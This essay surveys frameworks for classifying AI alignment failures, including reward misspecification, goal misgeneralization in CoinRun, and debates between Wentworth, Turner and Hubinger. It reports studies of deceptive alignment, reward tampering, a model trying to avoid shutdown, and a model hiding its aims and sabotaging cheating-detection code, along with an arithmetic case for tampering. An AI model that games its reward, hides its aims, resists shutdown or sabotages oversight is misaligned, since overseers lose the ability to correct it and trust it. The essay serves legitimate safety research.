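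| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boat race | Proxies | Wrong objective | Specification | Outer | Gaming | None |
| Green-arrow maze | Search | Poor training data | Robustness or specification | Inner, if it searches | Misgeneralization | None |
| Drift toward measurable goals | Proxies | Wrong objective or costly evaluation | Specification | Outer | Gaming | Many interacting systems |
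| Good behaviour only while watched | Search | No clear place | Specification | Inner, if it searches | Misgeneralization | Power-seeking |

Everyone attributes the boat's behaviour to its score. The last column is empty for the boat and the maze because the review covered only existential catastrophes.

The maze is a robustness problem by the 2017 definition, because the visible and hidden scores both reward reaching the exit. It can also be a specification problem by the broader 2018 definition, because the program's behaviour isn't what its designers intended. Ngo argued for the specification label at the time, reasoning that smarter systems will take on tasks less and less like those they trained on, so keeping the same goals is part of getting the goals right. Shah thought either label could fit. "Poor training data" is the nearest match among the sources of accident, but it doesn't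 cover the program's competent pursuit of the arrow. If the program doesn't search, its behaviour is a failure of objective robustness in Hubinger's scheme, but not of inner alignment.

Christiano's drift toward measurable goals fits two of the 2016 categories at different times. Early on, a city can still find out whether its residents are safer by investigating carefully for a year, so evaluation is possible but expensive. Later, nobody can carry out such an investigation, and the easily measured number is the wrong objective. The review's entry in the last column depends on its choice to analyse the story without systems that seek power. It made this choice despite Christiano's later comments that he had imagined such systems, partly because leaving them out made the story most different from the others.

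A model that behaves well only while it is watched is the hardest case to fit into the categories in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). The paper includes a robot that hides from people so that they can't tell it about new messes, but that robot is exploiting its reward. If a model earns a correct reward honestly throughout training and misbehaves only when it is no longer watched, neither a faulty objective nor ignorance explains the misbehavior.

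Leike and colleagues introduced their "absent supervisor" problem with a capable agent that fakes its way through tests, and compared it to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. In the game they built, however, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent loses points for stepping on a certain tile only in those episodes. This is a problem with proxies, because the agent would have no reason to behave differently when alone if the designers punished it every time it stepped on the tile. Changing the reward wouldn't help with an agent that fakes its tests, because its score was already correct.

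Hubinger held that deception of this kind is never an outer alignment problem. This follows from his definition, which covers only models that perform optimally on every input they ever receive, and a model that starts behaving badly after release doesn't do that. The review takes the same position in different terms, placing his account of deceptive alignment under goal misgeneralization.

### Where outer and inner come apart from proxies and search

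The table always pairs "outer" with "proxies" and "inner" with "search", but these are two different distinctions. Outer and inner alignment are comparisons between objectives, while proxies and search are causes of failure, and two objectives can differ without the difference causing a failure.

In the 2019 case with an outer gap but no inner one, the trainers want a program that goes to doors, but they reward it for reaching red things, and it learns to pursue red things. If doors are the only red things in the training mazes, the program may ignore a blue door in a new building and go to a red chair.

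If the trainers had rewarded doors instead, every program would have received the same score in every training maze. Training could therefore have produced the same program, which would have gone to the same red chair. Since the failure could still occur under a perfect criterion, it is a problem with search. The answer is similar under the 2022 definitions, where the failure would count as goal misgeneralization because the program never received bad feedback in training.

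A failure can also be a problem with proxies even when the program has an inner gap. Suppose the boat program plans ahead and its own objective is to hit targets, not to score points. That difference is an inner gap. But the circling is still a problem with proxies, because a better score would have trained it away.

Objectives can also be compared at any level. One reader of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* suggested treating the human designer as the base optimizer for the whole system, so that a mismatch between the designer and the AI would be an inner alignment problem one level up. Hubinger agreed that this view was valid but didn't find it helpful, because gradient descent isn't really trying to do anything. The reader's proposal works because it needs only two objectives to compare, whereas classifying a failure by its cause also requires knowing how training would have gone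 with a different score.

The two distinctions suit different purposes. Hubinger wanted a set of conditions that would together guarantee an aligned system, and comparing objectives at each step is a natural way to find them. Carlsmith needed to identify causes, because he was explaining why building systems with the right objectives might be hard, as part of a six-premise argument about risk.

### Failures that belong to no single system

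Most of these schemes classify what is wrong with a single AI system, so disasters that arise between systems are hard to fit into them. Andrew Critch described one such disaster in an account that Kenton and his co-authors reviewed. In it, companies automate management, then engineering, and companies that refuse lose out to those that automate. Eventually almost fully automated companies trade mainly with one another, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive. Competition pushes the remaining companies toward this result whichever jobs are automated first and whichever companies take part.

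*Threat Model Literature Review* puts this under specification gaming, since the companies maximise production at the expense of human welfare. But each system could be doing just what its owners asked, and replacing any one of them with a better-behaved system would leave the competition in place. Other readers thought the danger would no longer be existential if every AI were aligned with the person using it. Critch answered that people also have to cooperate on alignment, which can't be achieved by improving one system's score.

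These divisions also leave out careless or malicious use by people. Amodei and colleagues restricted themselves to accidents, CSET set aside the question of how to train operators, and Kenton and his co-authors concentrated on technical causes rather than poor decisions about how to use AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) later started from a wider list that covered misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. On that list, Carlsmith's two problems belong mostly under misalignment, and Critch's companies under structural risks.

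## Whether the two problems are really separate

The perfect-criterion test is to consider what would have happened if the selection criterion had been right. Some critics doubt that this separates the two problems. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that people could blame the same failure on either the criterion or the search, because training applies the criterion only to training cases. In 2022 Alex Turner, then at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, argued that people who warn about proxies wrongly assume that training makes a system pursue its score. A system that did come to pursue high scores for their own sake would seem to have both problems at once.

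### The coin at the end of the level

Until 2021 the maze with the green arrow was only a thought experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained programs that failed in the same way. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a platform game unrelated to the boat game CoastRunners. The player starts at the left of a computer-generated level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only way to score. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

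The agent still picked up some coins because they often lay in its path. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a later repetition with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

An agent that runs to the end of the level could be trying to move right or trying to reach the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Their training method also included a critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no noticeable difference. The critic therefore valued the wall while the agent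 moved right, even though the reward depended on the coin.

In another game, the agent used keys to open chests and scored points only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it could always use another key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

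To address doubts about whether such simple programs pursue anything, the researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path. The first was that the agent was heading for a particular square, and the second was that it just had a fixed response to each square. In a small grid world, the first explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for an agent that kept going to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. The comparison doesn't show whether either agent searches internally, and Langosco and colleagues didn't claim to have found a mesa-optimizer.

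By the perfect-criterion test, the CoinRun failure is a problem with search, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded exactly that. Langosco and colleagues also gave a simple way to tell it from a problem with proxies, by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. The boat circling in its lagoon scores very well, whereas the agent that runs past the coin gets nothing.

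### What a score covers

Wentworth's argument implies that even the CoinRun failure is a fault in the criterion. In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, he took outer alignment to mean that every system which performs well in training also performs well after deployment. By this definition, the objective and the training environment are at fault if even one possible system performs well in training but badly after deployment, as an agent that always runs to the right does in CoinRun.

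He put the argument mathematically. Let *π*\* be the policy that earns the most reward on average in the training environment:

π* = argmax_π E[Σ r_t | π]

Suppose training produces a policy *π* that behaves badly after deployment, and let *π*\* be a policy that earns the highest possible reward in training. If *π* earns as much as *π*\*, the objective is at fault, because a policy can get the best training score and still behave badly. If *π* earns less, training has failed to find a policy with the highest reward. So when the objective is sound, every failure comes from imperfect optimization.

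This reclassifies some familiar examples. Birth control becomes an outer failure, because wanting it didn't reduce our ancestors' reproduction when there wasn't any. Deceptive alignment also becomes an outer failure if the deceptive system gets the highest possible score in training. For Wentworth, an inner failure occurs when something exploits a weakness in the optimization process itself. His example is greedy genes, which raise their own chances of being inherited and can persist even if they make the organism somewhat less fit.

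The conclusion follows if the criterion consists only of the scores given in training, and if a tie between a good system and a bad one counts against the criterion. Richard Ngo objected to the first condition in the comments. He argued that no training environment is identical to the real world, so Wentworth's definition would make practically every failure after deployment an outer one. He thought Wentworth had treated the choice of environment as part of the choice of objective. Wentworth replied that the environments needn't be identical, as long as the training procedure can handle the kinds of change that matter. Hubinger agreed with Ngo, saying his own definition had only ever concerned the objective function.

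Wentworth then added an update to the essay. He accepted that the others' definitions divided the subject reasonably, although he found the names misleading, and restated his argument as a formula:

(outer alignment) + (no generalization error) + (full optimization) ⇒ alignment

This is a substantial concession, because the middle term gives the CoinRun failure its own category. It also keeps the correct part of his argument, that failures to generalize don't require an inner optimizer and so shouldn't count as evidence of one. A virus that spreads well among rodents on one island may fail on the mainland, even though nothing inside the virus is optimizing.

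The two faults respond to different changes, so the distinction is more than a label. As with the green arrow, changing the reward would not have helped the CoinRun designers, even if they had made the coin worth 1,000 points. But putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a DeepMind replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

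These experiments also showed imperfect optimization. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. Agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. The reward now favoured the right goal over the wrong one, but training had not fully optimized for it.

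Another commenter on Wentworth's essay described a grid world whose reward function mistakenly gives 100 points for stepping in lava, although none of the training grids contains lava. The function is fine if only the training grids count and badly wrong if all possible grids do, but correcting it would not change any training score. The perfect-criterion test can classify this case once we know how the system works. A program that uses the function to plan will walk into the lava because of the mistake, which is a problem with proxies. A trained network that doesn't use the function would have turned out the same with the mistake corrected, so if it walks into lava, that is a problem with search.

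Wentworth's objection is stronger when the criterion is not a written rule. Anyone can work out what the CoinRun reward would be for a coin in a new place. But if people train a system by rating its answers, there may be no fact about how they would have rated a factory plan that none of them could understand. In that case, we have to decide what they ought to have wanted before we can ask what a perfect version of their ratings would have prevented.

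### Does training make a system want its score?

Turner's objection begins with what a reward does to a network. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, the network tries an action and the training procedure then changes its adjustable numbers *θ* by

Δθ = α R ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

*R* is the reward, *α* sets the step size, and the gradient at the end is the direction of change that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*. The reward only determines how far the network's weights move in that direction, and the network never has to represent it. In CoinRun, nearly every rewarded run consisted largely of moves to the right, so the updates strengthened a habit of moving right along with any tendency to approach coins.

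*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner 2022) concludes that we shouldn't expect training to produce a system that aims at reward. It defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such a system would rather get the reward and no pizza. Turner later specified that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of planning with a model of the world. Langosco and colleagues used one of these methods, and their agent fits his claim because it ran past the only thing that gave it reward.

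Turner drew the consequences for outer and inner alignment in December 2022, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner 2022). Suppose designers want an AI to make diamonds. The usual approach is to find a way of grading plans for making diamonds, and then to build an AI that cares about getting high grades. But such an AI doesn't care about diamonds, and it will look for plans that fool the grader. An AI that wanted diamonds would have no reason to fool anyone about them. Turner was 95 percent confident that any grader could be fooled in this way. He tentatively suggested that edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy both result from designing an AI to seek high grades.

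He compared a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't need to resemble the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat doesn't represent what the trainer wants, and a dog that pursued it single-mindedly would never stand up, but the treat helps the trainer teach the dog to stand.

Turner's main evidence that good values can arise in this way was people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising the activity of his brain's reward system, even though past rewards helped to form his loyalty. Turner contrasted him with a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. It also gave her erotic sensations, and over two years she neglected her family and her hygiene to stimulate herself. He argued that human values are inner alignment failures with respect to the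 brain's reward system, and that we should be glad they are.

If Turner is right, showing that a score has a terrible maximum does not show that a network trained on that score will search for that maximum.

This doesn't eliminate problems with proxies, however, because they can occur in a system that isn't trying to get a high score, and the boat may not have been trying to. Turner's argument applies to a system that comes up with new ways of getting a high score, not to one that repeats behaviour its trainers mistakenly rewarded. He accepted that, other things being equal, it is better to reward an AI for good behaviour and penalise it for bad behaviour, and he saw nothing wrong with simply rewarding a chess program for winning.

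The argument also depends on the kind of training. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, looks ahead and chooses moves by their estimated chance of leading to a win, so it does optimize for something very close to its reward. Critics have complained that Turner's title doesn't account for systems like this.

Turner mainly criticised a strategy for building AI, rather than a way of explaining failures. He began with an interview in which Christiano said he didn't think you could look at a system and identify one part as outer alignment and another as inner. Christiano mostly used the terms for a two-step plan, in which designers first develop an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that has internalised it. Hubinger had also come to think that the "biggest mistake" in the terminology was assuming this plan, since finding a good loss function and then a model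 that optimizes it may not be the right way to build an aligned system.

One can reject the plan and still need to know what caused a failure. Turner's essay describes an example he had discussed with Hubinger. A trainer watches through one-way glass as an AI solves mazes, and presses a reward button whenever the AI seems to have touched a gold coin. The AI could cover the glass with a convincing video of itself touching gold. Turner thought this didn't matter if training had produced an AI that just wanted gold coins. By Turner's account, Hubinger agreed that it technically didn't matter, but expected that the trainer would need more data to rule out an AI that also liked silver coins.

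The two possible failures have different causes. If the AI learns to cover the glass because the trainer rewarded it for doing so, the trainer's button was a bad proxy. If it learns to like silver because no training maze contained any, the trainer pressed the button correctly every time, and the problem is with search. This distinction holds even though nobody is trying to make the AI care about the button.

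### Wanting the score for its own sake

Suppose the AI does come to care about the button. It learned an objective that its trainer never intended, which sounds like a problem with search. But the button is also a bad proxy, because the AI can press it, or get someone else to press it, without touching any gold.

Turner argued that a system of this kind could tamper with any reward. Something physical has to produce the reward, and a system with enough power over the world can raise its reward by altering whatever produces it. A penalty for tampering may not help. If honest work earns 1 point a day, and tampering brings a one-time penalty of 1,000 points but earns 100 points a day, a system that tampers is ahead by the eleventh day.

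Both descriptions are therefore true of the finished system, but they may not both explain how it came about. That depends on whether tampering ever raised the system's score during training. If it did, a better criterion would have scored those attempts low, and training would have discouraged them. If the system never had an opportunity to tamper, it received the same scores as an honest system would have, and no improvement to the scoring would have distinguished the two. The thermometer case in the DeepMind review can be classified either way for the same reason.

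*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) provides a little evidence on how easily this motive arises. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattery and ending with falsifying a checklist. They then gave it access, for the first time, to the code that calculated its reward. The model did generalize from the smaller cheats to rewriting this code, but in well under 1 percent of trials.

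Turner took the low rate as support for his view, but he now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022. The agents he originally had in mind would have no information about reward early in training, so they would have no thoughts about it for training to strengthen. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before anyone starts to reward the model.

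### When gaming a score spreads

In work published in 2025, researchers asked whether a model that learns to game its score also starts to behave badly in ways that nobody rewarded. The work followed a discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor, James Chua and colleagues collected over a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the way its work was assessed. The tasks were small and harmless, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The researchers fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4.1, on these examples. The models went on to game new tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also fantasised about establishing a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down.

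This is weaker evidence about scores than it looks, because the models learned by imitating written examples, and none of them discovered a loophole or was rewarded for using one. The experiment shows what a model may pick up from reading about an assistant that cheats, but not whether rewarding a model for cheating has the same effect.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues, came closer to answering it. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because they were vulnerable to those cheats. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it became worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked about its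 goals, in 50 percent of its responses it reasoned about how to hide its real aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

No part of the training rewarded sabotage. The reward was faulty because it encouraged cheating, and the sabotage came from how the model generalized. Without the reward for cheating, the model would not have come to sabotage in this way, and the researchers did find that preventing the cheating prevented the wider misconduct. Under the perfect-criterion test, the whole sequence is therefore a problem with proxies.

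That verdict is correct but incomplete. In another part of the experiment, the researchers added a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, and the same faulty reward still reinforced the cheating, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. The faulty reward therefore wasn't enough by itself to produce most of the wider misalignment, which also depended on how the model interpreted its cheating. The test can identify one necessary cause of a failure and still miss another.

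A problem with proxies can cause a failure of generalization, but they are different problems. In this experiment, researchers could remove most of the generalization failure while leaving the proxy problem in place. CoinRun shows that an agent can also generalize badly when nothing is wrong with its reward.

The Anthropic experiment doesn't show how often the same thing happens in ordinary training, because the researchers told the model about the cheats in advance and picked environments where those cheats would work.

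Studies from 2026 suggest that the spread depends heavily on the model and the details of training, although they used harmful or faulty data rather than gamed rewards. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the original result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Only 2 of the 12 consistently became broadly misaligned across training runs with different random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often avoid it.

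In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and end up better behaved, but they found no strong examples. This is compatible with the early-stopping result, because a model that stops training early may not have learned the task quite as thoroughly. They also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could be used to predict which questions it would later answer badly.

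*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) offers a simple account of this pattern. The closer a test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the more malicious the answers became after training. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. The paper also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another, which counts against the popular idea that these models all adopt the same evil character.

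If the effects of gamed rewards spread in a similar way, we could predict fairly little about how far the damage will extend from knowing that a score is faulty. The extent would depend on what the model had learned before, how long it trained and what the gamed tasks resembled. These are facts about the search, so two developers with the same scoring flaw could get very different models.

An agent's motives can be hard to classify outside a controlled experiment. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

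### Different repairs

The best defence of the separation is practical, because fixing the boat program required a different score and fixing the CoinRun agent required different levels.

Anthropic's remedies divide in the same way. Preventing the model from cheating corrects what the training rewards, while telling it that cheating is acceptable leaves the reward unchanged and alters what the model learns from it. The researchers also tried ordinary safety training, which uses people's preferences to reward good behaviour in conversations. The model then behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned on longer tasks with tools. This resembles the case of the coin at the end of the level, because a model that behaves well only in conversations does as well in that training as one that behaves well everywhere. More varied safety training worked better.

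Some repairs for the search problem don't need new scores. The 2023 CoinRun study tested an agent called ACE, which kept learning in levels where the coin had moved but received no information about reward there. ACE turned back for the coin in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level. A change in reward can't explain this improvement, because both agents received the same rewards.

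However, the usual way to repair a problem with search is to add training cases, and somebody has to score them. Turner described how this could go wrong with an AI that already cares about people. Its trainers want it never to leave the laboratory without permission, so they construct situations that might tempt it to. In one, the AI believes that someone outside is dying and that there is no time to ask. It leaves to help, and the trainers penalise it. The new case was meant to make the AI's good behaviour more reliable, but the penalty teaches it to care less about someone who is dying.

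The trainers in this story tried to fix a problem with search and created a problem with proxies. They could have avoided the new problem by thinking harder about that one case. But the cases that matter most for a very capable system are the ones where people are least able to judge what it should have done and where its training is most likely to have left its goal undetermined.
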